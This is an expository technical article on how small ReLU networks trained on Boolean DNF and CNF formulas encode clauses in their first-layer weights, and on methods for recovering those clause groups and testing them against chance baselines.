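In the map of negative neurons, partners tend to have opposite signs. Adler and colleagues describe this as essentially an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two variables is on. A single neuron detects only one of the two cases. For example, ReLU(x3 − x11) responds to x3 without x11, but not to x11 without x3. The full XOR requires a second neuron with the signs reversed, so that the sum ReLU(x3 − x11) + ReLU(x11 − x3) is 1 exactly when the two variables differ.

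The gradient suggests how these opposite signs arise. When neuron i is active, a plain gradient step changes W1ᵢⱼ by η(t − y)vᵢxⱼ. In a negative neuron, this raises the weights of the active inputs on a "false" example and lowers them on a "true" one. Partners can only be on together in a "true" example, so their weights often fall together but never rise together. If x3 starts with the larger weight, x3 alone activates the neuron more often than x11 alone, so its weight gets more of the increases and the gap widens.

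In a positive neuron, the updates have the opposite sign. The weights of partners rise together, and the larger one falls more often on its own, which narrows the gap between them. This reasoning ignores the other inputs and Adam's adjustments, but it agrees with both filtered maps.

Longer clauses need a different pattern. For a clause of four variables a, b, c and d, Adler and colleagues describe a negative neuron with weights of −1, −1, −1 and +2 and a bias of +1. It computes

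ReLU(−a − b − c + 2d + 1)

| Variables that are on | Sum including the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | −3 + 2 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| b, c, d | −2 + 2 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| c, d | −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| d | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| a, b, c | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0 |
| none | 1 | 1 |

When the clause is complete, the neuron's activation is 0, so it doesn't counteract the positive neurons. When any one of a, b or c is missing, its activation is 1, and an output weight of −5 would subtract 5 from the sigmoid's input. This is useful because each "false" example in these experiments had a clause with exactly three of its four variables on.

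However, the neuron does not activate when only d is missing. Other negative neurons can cover this case by having their positive weight on a different variable. If four neurons each have their positive weight on a different variable, any input missing exactly one of the four variables activates three of them.

Clauses with a negated variable need different signs in the positive neurons too. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 32 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on

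(x8 AND x17 AND x20 AND NOT x28) OR (NOT x10 AND x19 AND x22 AND x23)

The codes are {1, 3, 4, 6} and {1, 2, 3, 5}. In these rows, the negated variable has a negative weight and the other three have positive weights, so a reader who looked only for four blue cells would miss both codes. The output was 0.9999 with x8, x17, x20 and the irrelevant x1 on. Turning on x28 instead of x1 reduced it to 0.0015, because x28 suppressed the positive neurons of the first code and activated negative neurons.

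### Telling AND from OR by the biases

Matching positive weights fit both an AND and an OR, so the biases are needed to tell them apart. Without the −1 that makes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) an AND, the neuron is active whenever at least one variable is on. Positive neurons should therefore have clearly negative biases if they compute ANDs, and biases near zero if they compute ORs.

Adler and colleagues tested this in ten training runs with 10,000 inputs each. They compared formulas like the one with eight pairs to a simple OR of all 16 variables, and measured only the biases of the positive neurons.

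| Task | Average bias | Largest absolute bias |
|---|---|---|
| OR of eight two-variable ANDs | −0.61 | 1.54 |
| OR of all 16 variables | 0.0079 | 0.0306 |

The difference in bias is large and in the expected direction, but the inputs differed as well as the formulas. The AND networks' inputs each had two to six active variables. In the OR task, each variable was on with a probability of 0.043, so about half of the inputs had no active variables. This could explain some of the difference in bias. Training networks for both tasks on the same inputs would be a cleaner comparison.

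A bias is also meaningful only in relation to the weights in its row, because rescaling changes both. For a neuron with a weight of w on both partners and a bias of −b, the ratio b/w determines what it computes on those two inputs:

- At 0, it computes an OR, although its activation is twice as large when both variables are on.
- Between 0 and 1, it computes a soft AND that leaks when one variable is on.
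- From 1 up to but not including 2, it computes an AND without leakage.
- At 2 or more, it never fires on this pair alone.

The OR networks also show why leaving the negative neurons out of the table can be misleading. When every input is off, positive neurons with biases near zero contribute almost nothing, so without an output bias the estimate would be about one half. To output "false", the network needs at least one negative neuron with a positive bias, which is active even without any input.

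In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) define a code for four-variable clauses as requiring a neuron with four positive weights, a negative bias and a positive output weight. These requirements make it more likely that the neuron computes an AND, but they would exclude some rows in crowded networks. Adler and colleagues found that almost all positive neurons have negative biases when a formula has few clauses, but that positive biases become increasingly common from about 15 to 20 clauses onwards. They suggest that negative weights within the row then provide the suppression instead of the bias.

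### When the codes are in the negative neurons

Looking only at positive neurons works for a DNF formula because a single true clause settles the answer as "true". An AND of ORs, known as conjunctive normal form (CNF), has the opposite property: a single failed clause settles the answer as "false". Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on

(x3 OR x11) AND (x9 OR x12) AND (x2 OR x8) AND (x0 OR x10) AND (x13 OR x14) AND (x4 OR x7) AND (x1 OR x5) AND (x6 OR x15)

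They used 40,000 inputs in which each variable was on with probability 0.75, so the formula was true for about 60% of them. They expected the hidden layer to compute the ORs and the output unit to combine them with an AND.

Most of the neurons had negative output weights, and the few with positive output weights showed little structure. The codes were in the negative neurons and consisted of matching negative input weights. In simplified form, a neuron in the code for (x3 OR x11) computes ReLU(1 − x3 − x11). This is 1 when both variables are off and 0 otherwise, so the neuron detects when the clause fails. Its negative output weight then pushes the answer towards "false". If no clause fails, small contributions from the positive neurons are enough to make the answer "true".

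The network therefore computes

NOT ((NOT x3 AND NOT x11) OR (NOT x9 AND NOT x12) OR ...)

with one AND for each of the eight clauses. De Morgan's laws, which convert between ANDs and ORs by means of negation, show that this is equivalent to the original formula. Anyone who drew only the positive neurons would have concluded that the network had no codes.

Adler and colleagues suggest that the network tends to learn DNF formulas, but a simpler explanation may be the number of neurons needed to compute an OR with ReLUs. The sum x3 + x11 is 2 when both variables are on. If the output unit adds up such sums, two satisfied clauses with one active variable each give the same total as one clause with two active variables and another with none, because 1 + 1 = 2 + 0. The sum can be capped at 1 with a second neuron, as in x3 + x11 − ReLU(x3 + x11 − 1). The network instead learned the form 1 − ReLU(1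 − x3 − x11), which gives the same result with a single neuron and a constant that all the clauses can share.

The biases in this network are less regular than in the DNF case. Most are positive but smaller than the simplified formula requires, and some are negative. Since about 12 of the 16 inputs are on at a time, positive weights elsewhere in a row usually make up the difference.

Swapping the "true" and "false" labels would also swap the two groups. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), multiplying every output weight by −1 turns a network for one labelling into a network for the other without changing W1. The safe procedure is therefore to draw both maps and look for matching columns of either sign.

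### Shared neurons without a shortage

Training produced overlapping codes in the 16-input network, although sharing neurons was unnecessary. Eight neurons, one for each clause, plus a ninth with a fixed negative contribution, would have computed the formula exactly.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one way neurons can become polysemantic even when there is no shortage of neurons: perpendicular feature directions are rotated so that they no longer line up with individual neurons. Such a rotation can't explain the shared neurons here, because ReLU activations are never negative, and two vectors without negative entries are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. Codes that share a neuron therefore always interfere to some extent.

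Adler and colleagues offer a combinatorial explanation. Far more solutions use overlapping codes than give each clause its own neurons, so there are probably far more local minima (solutions that no small change would improve) with overlapping codes. Gradient descent is then more likely to settle in one of these. As a rough count, there are 8,008 ways to choose six of 16 neurons, so there are about 1.7 × 10³¹ ways to give each of eight clauses a six-neuron code. If each neuron can serve at most one clause, there are at most 9¹⁶ arrangements, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

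Nobody has tested this explanation, and Adler and colleagues call for more evidence or a proof. The count doesn't show how many of the arrangements are local minima, or how often training from random weights leads to each. In one case, abundance also didn't decide the outcome. *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs* (Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2022) studies formulas in which each variable occurs once, as in the 16-input example. Many networks fit the training data perfectly, but gradient methods converged to compact solutions whose neurons aligned with single clauses.

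Their setting differed in two ways that could matter. They used a convex network. A network with one ReLU layer is convex if none of its output weights is negative, so theirs probably had no negative neurons to cancel false signals. They also drew inputs from the uniform distribution, so on average half of the variables were on at a time. Shared neurons would then produce false signals far more often than with two to six active variables out of 16. Repeating the 16-input experiment with more and more active variables would show whether sharing survives because sparse inputs keep false signals rare.

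Training can also settle on shared neurons even when they reduce accuracy. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong and colleagues trained a network with only eight hidden neurons on eight clauses of four variables. One neuron per clause would in principle have been enough, but the network reached only 78.7% accuracy and had clear codes for only four of the clauses. They then split each neuron's inputs between two new neurons, which doubled the number of neurons without adding non-zero weights, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split kept each clause's variables together, and to 88.7% when it was random. The original network had evidently missed a better solution of the same size, as Adler and colleagues' explanation would predict, though this doesn't show that the number of solutions was the reason.

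In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) propose a different cause, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Their network has to reproduce its input features, only one of which is on at a time, and a penalty on activations favours using few neurons. Random initial weights make one neuron slightly better suited to a feature than the others. Training strengthens this advantage until that neuron alone represents the feature. If the same neuron happens to be best for two features, it may end up representing both.

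With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same best neuron. In about half of these cases, their weights have opposite signs and they can share the neuron, because the ReLU at the output removes the negative signal one feature causes for the other. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/(4m). Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula.

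Both explanations allow sharing without a shortage of neurons, and the random starting weights play a role in both. But as the number of neurons m grows, incidental sharing should become rare, whereas the imbalance between overlapping and separate codes increases. For eight features and 16 neurons, the formula predicts about one shared neuron, while the three codes in the table above already share five (0, 6, 8, 10 and 15).

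Sharing also persists in wider networks. With four clauses and 64 hidden neurons, Adler and colleagues found an average of about 14 positive code rows per clause. Only about half of the neurons were positive, so the four codes had about 56 memberships among roughly 32 neurons and had to overlap. The formula would predict almost no sharing. The comparison is imperfect because Lecomte and colleagues studied a different task, with a penalty that concentrates each feature in one neuron. But without such a penalty, chance collisions between single neurons can't explain codes this long.

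A third possibility is that gradient updates produce codes of several neurons. A "true" example raises the weights of the active inputs in every active positive neuron at once, and nothing in the update favours one neuron per clause. Long codes in a small layer then have to overlap.

One experiment that could help separate these explanations is to start from the solution with one neuron per clause, add a little noise to all the weights and resume training. If the neurons remained separate, that solution would be stable, leaving the question of why training from random weights rarely reaches it. If they drifted into shared codes, the number of local minima could not be the main reason, because training would be leaving a working solution for a shared one.

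## Recovering the groups when the formula is unknown

Sorting the columns of W1 by clause requires the formula, and in most uses of neural networks nobody has one. For formulas made of two-variable clauses, Adler and colleagues used a short calculation to recover the pairs of inputs from W1 alone, without the biases, the output weights or any activations.

### Matching columns by their absolute weights

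The calculation replaces every weight with its absolute value, correlates every column with every other column, and matches each input to the one whose column correlates most strongly with its own. The correlation between columns a and b is

r = Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

where ā and b̄ are the column averages. It is 1 when the two columns rise and fall together from neuron to neuron, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls.

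Absolute values help because partners often have opposite signs in negative neurons. In a signed comparison, these neurons lower the partners' similarity, while positive neurons raise it. With absolute values, both kinds of neuron raise it, as long as the partners' weights are similar in size.

An invented network for (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) shows the effect:

| Neuron | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
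| 1 (positive) | 2 | 1.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 2 (positive) | −0.5 | −0.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 (negative) | 1.5 | −1.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The absolute columns of x1 and x2 are (2, 0.5, 1.5) and (1.9, 0.6, 1.4), with averages of 1.33 and 1.3. The top of the fraction comes to 1.000 and the bottom to 1.002, so the correlation is 0.998. The same calculation for every pair, next to the raw dot products, gives:

| Pair | Correlation of absolute weights | Raw dot product, neurons 1 and 2 | Raw dot product, all three neurons |
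|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.998 | 4.10 | 2.00 |
| x3, x4 | 0.9999 | 3.90 | 3.70 |
| x1, x3 | −0.93 | −2.00 | −1.40 |
| x1, x4 | −0.92 | −2.10 | −2.85 |
| x2, x3 | −0.90 | −2.15 | −2.71 |
| x2, x4 | −0.90 | −2.22 | −1.52 |

Neuron 3 adds 1.5 × (−1.4) = −2.1 to the raw dot product of x1 and x2, which cuts it by about half. The raw dot products still give the right partners here, but they would not if the network had three copies of neuron 3. The dot product of x1 and x2 would then be −2.2 and that of x1 and x3 would be −0.2, so x1 would be matched with x3. The absolute correlation of x1 and x2 would still be 0.997.

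Another remedy would be to drop the negative neurons and compare signed weights in the rest. But that requires the output weights, and it would fail for an AND of ORs, where the codes are in the negative neurons.

Taking absolute values also discards information about which variables share a clause. If a positive neuron has a weight of 2 on one variable and −2 on another, the signs suggest that the variables belong to different clauses, but the absolute values are the same. The algorithm therefore depends on differences in size between the weights of different clauses.

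The absolute correlation also depends on the arbitrary scale of the rows. Rescaling neuron 3 by a factor of 10 raises the absolute correlation of x1 and x4 from −0.92 to 0.94. The correct partner still has the highest correlation, but the margin falls from 1.9 to 0.06. Scaling each row by the size of its output weight first would remove this dependence, but it would require the output weights as well as W1.

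### The recovery test

Adler and colleagues tested the algorithm on layers of several widths, with larger formulas for wider layers, and on training sets of several sizes. For each combination, they drew ten random formulas and trained a network on each. They then measured each network's error on new inputs and counted how many pairs the algorithm identified correctly.

With enough training data, the algorithm almost always reconstructed the whole formula. It needed about as much data as the network needed to learn the task, and recovery was nearly perfect where test error was low.

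Random guessing would do much worse. With 16 inputs, each has 15 possible partners, so guessing would get about one of the 16 matches right. But the correlations between true partners must exceed those that arise by chance. Across 16 neurons, the correlation between two unrelated columns typically varies by about 0.26 around zero, and the highest among an input's 14 wrong candidates would be around 0.44. With 64 inputs and 64 neurons, the highest wrong correlation falls to about 0.3 despite the 62 wrong candidates, because each correlation averages over more neurons.

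The matches may not be symmetric. The best match for x1 may be x2 while the best match for x2 is x5, in which case the output is not a valid pairing. One could fix this by choosing the complete pairing with the highest total correlation, which standard matching algorithms find quickly.

Asymmetry is also a useful warning sign because checking for it doesn't require the formula. If the 120 correlations among 16 inputs were independent random numbers, about four pairs of inputs would be each other's best match on average. All 16 inputs would form eight such pairs in only about one in 23,000 networks, so a complete set of mutual matches is evidence of real structure even without the formula.

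### Groups of more than two inputs

In a clause of four variables, each input has three partners, so an algorithm that returns only the closest one can't reveal the whole group. An older method, from *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017), also starts from absolute first-layer weights but searches for groups of any size. These groups are statistical interactions, meaning sets of inputs whose joint effect on the output is not just the sum of their separate effects. The inputs to an AND form one such set.

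For a network with one hidden layer, the score for a group of inputs at neuron i is the absolute value of the output weight vᵢ times the group's smallest absolute weight in row i. The smallest weight matters because a neuron can't combine inputs if one of them has zero weight. Multiplying a row by a nonzero constant and dividing vᵢ by the same constant doesn't change the score.

Testing every group would take too long, because 16 inputs form 65,519 groups of two or more. The method instead ranks each neuron's inputs by absolute weight and tests only the top two, the top three and so on. That leaves at most 15 groups per neuron, or 240 for 16 neurons. If several neurons produce the same group, the method adds their scores.

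Shared codes are a problem for this shortcut. Neuron 4 of the 16-input network serves four clauses, so its strongest weights mix variables from several of them. A simpler variant scores every pair of inputs across all neurons. It suits shared codes better because partners share more code rows than other pairs do.

Tsang and colleagues tested the pairwise variant on ten artificial functions. On average, an interacting pair outscored a non-interacting one about 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the best of the older statistical methods. Their networks had 140 neurons in the first layer for ten inputs, and a penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero, so there was little pressure to share neurons.

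They also checked the groups when the right answer was unknown. They trained a restricted model that could combine inputs only within the detected groups, and compared its accuracy with that of an unrestricted network. On California house prices, the top-ranked pair was longitude and latitude. With just two groups, the restricted model achieved about 99% of the improvement that the unrestricted network gained from interactions between inputs.

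### Clustering the Gram matrix

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, by Kong and colleagues, takes another approach to larger clauses. It uses the Gram matrix,

G = W1ᵀ W1

whose entry in row j and column k is the dot product of columns j and k of W1. If the inputs to each clause have similar columns and different clauses don't, a Gram matrix sorted by clause has bright square blocks along its diagonal.

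These dot products keep their signs, which does less harm in four-variable clauses than in two-variable ones. A clause of four contains six pairs of variables. In a positive neuron with four weights of 1, all six products are 1. In a negative neuron with weights of −1, −1, −1 and 1, three products are 1 and three are −1, so they cancel. The cancellation is incomplete if the weights differ in size. For example, with 2 in place of the 1, the six products add up to −3. A two-variable clause has only one product, so a negative neuron with opposite signs always reduces the match.

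There is also a theoretical reason to expect the Gram matrix to reflect the task. Under the Neural Feature Ansatz, which *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) describes in its background section, the Gram matrix of trained weights captures how strongly different directions in the input influence the output. More precisely, it is proportional to some power of the average gradient outer product. The entry of that matrix for inputs j and k is the average over the data of

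(∂f/∂xⱼ)(∂f/∂xₖ)

where f is the network's output. As a rough stand-in for a DNF formula, take f = x1x2x3x4 + x5x6x7x8 and let each variable be on independently with probability p. The derivative with respect to x1 is x2x3x4. Since x² = x for a Boolean variable, the entry for x1 and x2 is the average of x1x2x3x4, which is p⁴. The entry for x1 and x5 is the average of x2x3x4x6x7x8, which is p⁶. With p = 1/4, the entry within a clause is 16 times as large. For clauses of two variables, both entries are p², so the Gram matrix would give no hint of the pairs.

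However, the ansatz does not hold for every network. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved versions of it for networks without nonlinear activations. They also found nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily well but violate the ansatz. For ReLU networks, it is a reason to try the Gram matrix, but it does not guarantee that the groups will appear.

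Kong and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to turn the matrix into groups. The user chooses k, the number of groups. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one and moves each centre to the average of its items, then repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Here the items are inputs, and each input's row of the Gram matrix lists how similar its column is to all the others.

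Two scores measured how well the clusters matched the true clauses. Pairwise agreement is the fraction of all pairs of inputs that both groupings put together or both separate. The adjusted Rand index corrects for agreement by chance, so it is about 0 for random groups and 1 for perfect recovery.

The correction for chance matters a great deal because most pairs of inputs are easy to classify. With eight clauses of four variables, 448 of the 496 pairs belong to different clauses, so even a random division into eight groups of four has a pairwise agreement of about 83%. If clustering recovered four clauses exactly but scrambled the other four so that no two inputs from the same clause stayed together, agreement would be 90%, but the adjusted Rand index would be only 0.45.

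The experiments varied either the number of neurons, with eight clauses, or the number of clauses, with a fixed number of neurons, and ran ten trials per setting. They compared ordinary networks with networks in which each neuron's inputs had been divided between new neurons, which also improved accuracy. When this split kept each clause's variables together, clustering recovered the clauses better than in the ordinary networks in every setting, though the gap was not always large. As the ordinary networks gained neurons, recovery improved and approached the level seen in the split networks.

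The split networks' higher scores are weak evidence that weights reveal unknown groups. The experimenters used the clauses to decide which weights to set to zero, so the positions of the zeros already contain information about the groups. The ordinary networks are the fairer test, and their clusters were less accurate when neurons were scarce, which is also when networks have to share neurons most.

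### Image tasks

Kong and colleagues then tried the method on image classifiers, where the groups are unknown. After training, they clustered the rows of the Gram matrix and split each neuron so that inputs in the same cluster stayed together. For comparison, they split other copies of the networks at random. If the clusters were the image equivalent of clauses, splitting by cluster should have worked better than splitting at random, as splitting by clause did on the Boolean tasks.

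It made almost no difference. The table gives the average test accuracy over ten trials for the narrowest and widest networks in each task:

| Task | Hidden neurons before splitting | No split | Split by cluster | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
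| ImageNet-100 | 3 | 38.5% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 16 | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.2% |

Across the 21 combinations of task and width, the two kinds of split never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points. Random splitting was ahead in 11, clustering was ahead in 4, and they tied in 6. Kong and colleagues conclude that the clustering probably did not find the true feature structure.

That is the most natural reading, but accuracy tests the groups only indirectly. Perhaps almost any split reduces interference in these networks, and the exact grouping matters little for accuracy. There may also be no clean groups. The inputs for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, were single pixels, and one pixel can matter to many features. For the other two tasks, the inputs were the numbers that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, uses to summarise a picture. One of these numbers may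 mean nothing by itself.

A Boolean experiment supports this last concern. When the researchers placed a trainable layer between the variables and W1, the columns of W1 no longer corresponded to single variables. The formula still had eight clauses, so there were real groups to find, but splitting by cluster and splitting at random differed by at most 1.9 points at widths from four to 32 neurons.

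Splitting by cluster clearly beat a random split in one experiment, in which a convolutional network learned from the raw CIFAR-100 images and passed 512 numbers to the classifier. With eight hidden neurons, accuracy was 42.3% after splitting by cluster and 14.9% after a random split. The advantage largely disappeared from 16 neurons upwards. The eight-neuron result is hard to count as a successful recovery of features, because the unsplit network scored 1%, chance level for 100 classes. The clusters probably came from a network that had not yet learned to classify anything, so something other than learned groups may explain the benefit.

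Comparing clusters across networks would be a more direct test. If the groups come from the task, several networks trained from different random starting weights should produce similar clusters. The adjusted Rand index can measure this similarity, and it doesn't require the true groups.

### What recovery adds to a sorted picture

Column matching is less open to the charge of circularity than a map sorted by the known formula, because it uses the formula only at the end, to check the result. The algorithm could have returned any of about two million wrong pairings. It also requires no visual judgement. By contrast, Bebchuk and Shavit measure how close weights are to the codes of clauses they already know. This is useful for following a code through training, but it can't show that the clauses could have been discovered.

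Knowing the formula probably influenced the algorithm's design, since taking absolute values is an obvious step only to someone who has seen, in a sorted map, that partners have opposite signs in negative neurons. Testing the finished algorithm on many new formulas is a good safeguard against fitting it to one network.

A more serious problem is that inputs from the same clause can occur together unusually often in the training data. Half of the examples for the 16-input network were "true", and if a "true" example has only two variables on, those two must form a clause. If the two answers are equally common among examples with two variables on, a given clause's pair appears 14 times as often as a given pair of non-partners. Someone could find the formula by counting which inputs occur together, without a network or even the labels. Recovering the groups shows that W1 contains the grouping,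 but part of that grouping could reflect these co-occurrences. Training another network on the same inputs with shuffled labels would show how much of the matching remains.

Recovery also assumes that each input is meaningful on its own and that the groups overlap little. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can perform poorly on interlinked interactions such as x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3, whose three overlapping pairs are easy to mistake for one group of three. On a task of distinguishing the letters A–M from N–Z, the method put all 16 inputs in a single group, which is little help in understanding how the network works.

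Overlapping features can also make unrelated columns look alike. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 128 inputs to detect four consecutive 1s in a string. Neighbouring inputs share up to three of the possible runs of four, and inputs four or more places apart share none, so no division into separate groups fits the task. The columns of nearby inputs were correlated, as expected, but the columns of inputs far apart in the string also showed a strong, regular pattern of correlations.

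Their best guess is that once a neuron has finished a run of four positive weights, the next run tends to appear on a different neuron. They think each neuron would then alternate between regions four inputs long where it is more likely to code for a run and regions of the same length where it is less likely. Inputs eight places apart would often have weights of the same sign, although no run of four contains both. An algorithm that groups inputs by the similarity of their columns could wrongly put them in the same group.

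## Counting sign patterns and comparing them with chance

A sorted map can show that codes exist in one trained network, but it doesn't measure how many rows each clause gets or how that number changes as the formula grows. To measure this, Adler and colleagues counted, for each neuron and each four-variable clause, how many of the neuron's weights on those four variables were positive. They averaged the counts over clauses and networks and compared them with counts from random signs.

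### Five patterns and their chance rates

Four weights have 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements of signs. If each sign is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each arrangement has a probability of 1/16. Grouping the arrangements by their number of positive weights gives five patterns. The last column of the table shows how many rows per clause would have each pattern by chance in a network with 32 positive neurons.

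| Pattern | Positive weights | Arrangements | Chance rate | Expected rows out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4P | 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 2 |
| 3P1N | 3 | 4 | 4/16 | 8 |
| 2P2N | 2 | 6 | 6/16 | 12 |
| 3N1P | 1 | 4 | 4/16 | 8 |
| 4N | 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 2 |

In a positive neuron, a code row for a clause without negated variables has the pattern 4P. Raw counts of different patterns are not comparable because each pattern has its own chance level. For example, six 4P rows would be three times the number expected by chance, while nine 2P2N rows would be fewer than expected for that pattern.

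If a weight is positive with probability p instead of one half, the chance of m positive weights out of four is

C(4, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)⁴⁻ᵐ

where C(4, m) is the number of arrangements in the table. For 4P this is p⁴, which grows quickly with p. Out of 32 rows, chance would produce 2 with the 4P pattern at p = 0.5, 4.1 at p = 0.6 and 7.7 at p = 0.7. Any comparison with chance therefore has to use the right share of positive weights.

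### From two clauses to 64

In the main experiment, the networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses. Adler and colleagues chose the clauses at random, so clauses could share variables. In formulas with more than eight clauses, some clauses had to share variables, because 32 variables are only enough for eight clauses that don't overlap. For each combination of network width and number of clauses, they drew ten formulas and trained a network on each for up to 100 epochs, using 20,000 examples.

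Half of the examples were "true", with all four variables in one clause on and up to two others. In the "false" examples, one clause had exactly three of its four variables on, and four to six variables were on in total. Adler and colleagues note that this choice of inputs strongly affects the number of patterns, but not the general trends.

With 64 neurons and four clauses, about 14 positive neurons per clause had the 4P pattern. If 32 neurons were positive and the signs in their rows were random and equally likely, an average of two per clause would have it, and a given clause would have 14 or more in only about two of every billion matrices.

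The 4N pattern was also much more common than expected by chance when there were few clauses. Adler and colleagues think the 4N rows offset the 4P rows, because variables with negative weights reduce false signals. The mixed patterns were all less common than expected by chance.

As the number of clauses grew, each clause had fewer 4P rows. The 4N count reached the chance level at around 30 clauses. The 4P count also approached chance but was still above it at 64 clauses. 3P1N and 3N1P rose from below chance to slightly above it, and 2P2N stayed below chance throughout. Adler and colleagues interpret 3P1N as an approximation the network uses when it has no more room for 4P. The rise of 3P1N coincided with the spread of positive biases in positive neurons, which fits their view that a negative weight can replace a negative bias.

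In the negative neurons, which respond to incomplete clauses, 3N1P was the most overrepresented pattern when there were few clauses, and 2P2N replaced it as the number grew. The other three patterns were less common than expected by chance. The evidence from negative neurons is weaker than that from positive neurons, at least when there are many clauses. In a separate experiment with 64 clauses and 128 hidden neurons, 4P was almost 1.7 times as common in positive neurons as in random matrices, but 3N1P was only 1.16 times as common in negative neurons.

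### What the random matrices leave out

For each number of clauses, Adler and colleagues filled ten matrices with random signs, matching the number of positive neurons and the share of positive weights in the trained networks rather than assuming that signs were equally likely. They then averaged the counts across the ten matrices.

A surplus of positive weights does not by itself explain the 14 4P rows out of 32. It would produce that many only if about 81% of the weights were positive, since 0.81⁴ × 32 is about 14. The actual share was close to half across the whole matrix, though Adler and colleagues describe a small surplus in the positive neurons' weights on clause variables. A general surplus would also make 4N rarer, but 4N was more common.

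The baseline does not account for differences between rows. Suppose that 16 of the 32 positive neurons have 90% positive weights and the other 16 have 10%, with the signs otherwise random. Overall, half of the weights are positive, so the baseline predicts two 4P rows per clause. The actual average would be

32 × (0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 10.5

and there would be just as many 4N rows. Such a matrix would have an excess of both patterns, as the trained networks do, without any relation between its signs and the clauses.

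### Clauses with one negated variable

An experiment with negated variables makes this explanation unlikely. Adler and colleagues repeated the counts for formulas in which every clause had three ordinary variables and one negated variable, such as (x8 AND x17 AND x20 AND NOT x28). They split the 3P1N pattern (three positive weights and one negative) into two versions. In the aligned version, the negative weight is on the negated variable, as in a code row. In the non-aligned version, it is on one of the other three variables.

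If the signs are equally likely, the aligned version of 3P1N occurs by chance in 1/16 of rows and the non-aligned version in 3/16. Counting the two together would partly hide an excess of aligned rows, because three quarters of the 3P1N rows expected by chance are not aligned.

In positive neurons, the aligned pattern appeared far more often than expected by chance, and its count fell as the number of clauses grew, much as the 4P count had for ordinary clauses. The 4P pattern now appeared about as often as expected by chance. In negative neurons, 2P2N was the characteristic pattern when there were few clauses, but with more clauses its frequency looked random.

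Unequal rows can't explain this result. In the example with shares of 90% and 10%, we would expect only about 1.2 of the 32 rows to be aligned, fewer than the two expected from equally likely signs. 4P would also still be far too common. The dominant pattern changed with the formula, as the coding hypothesis predicts.

Differences between columns could still produce the aligned pattern. Suppose that in positive neurons the weights on x8, x17 and x20 are each positive in 80% of rows and the weight on x28 is negative in 80%, all independently. The aligned pattern then appears in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of rows. The network would have learned which variables count for and against "true", but its weights would not tie the four variables of a clause to the same neurons. A code requires that tie, so a good baseline has to preserve column totals as well as row totals.

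### Shuffling clauses and shuffling signs

Shuffling the variable names in the formula and leaving the weights alone is a simple way to preserve much more of the matrix. This extends the control with wrong pairings to clauses that overlap, since renaming variables consistently doesn't change how many variables two clauses share. If the real clauses have many more 4P rows than the shuffled ones, the excess depends on which variables appear in the same clause.

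The shuffle should include only variables that the formula uses. Unused variables have much smaller weights, which tend to be negative in positive neurons, so including them would make the real clauses look better than they should. Having few clauses also limits the number of alternatives. Eight variables form only 35 pairs of four-variable clauses, so no test on one such network can give a probability below 1/35. Combining the results of ten networks makes lower probabilities possible.

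Shuffling the signs themselves offers more control over what stays fixed. Gionis, Mannila and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization*, describe a method for tables of 0s and 1s that preserves every row total and every column total. For sign patterns, a 1 can stand for a positive weight and a 0 for a negative one. The method looks for two rows and two columns that intersect in one of these arrangements and exchanges it for the other:

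| | Column A | Column B | | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row u | 1 | 0 | becomes | 0 | 1 |
| Row v | 0 | 1 | becomes | 1 | 0 |

Each row and column still has as many 1s as before. After many swaps, the table is close to a random one with the original row and column totals. Choosing only among the possible swaps would favour tables that allow many swaps. The algorithm should therefore pick cells at random and, if they can't be swapped, count the attempt as a step that leaves the table unchanged.

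Gionis and colleagues use two tables of 120 rows to show how much row totals can matter. Columns X and Y are the same in each table, and X and Y are both 1 in the same 60 rows. In one table, these rows are otherwise ordinary. In 1,000 shuffled versions of it, X and Y were both 1 in 52.4 rows on average and never in more than 59, so the overlap of 60 was clearly unusual. In the other table, the 60 rows consist almost entirely of 1s. Its shuffled versions had an average overlap of 63.2, so 60 was slightly less than expected. A test using only columns X and Y could not have distinguished the two cases.

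To test codes, an experimenter would apply the swaps to the positive neurons and the clause variables, then count the 4P rows again. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled matrices with at least as many 4P rows as the real matrix, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. If none of 999 shuffled matrices reached the real count, the p-value would be 0.001.

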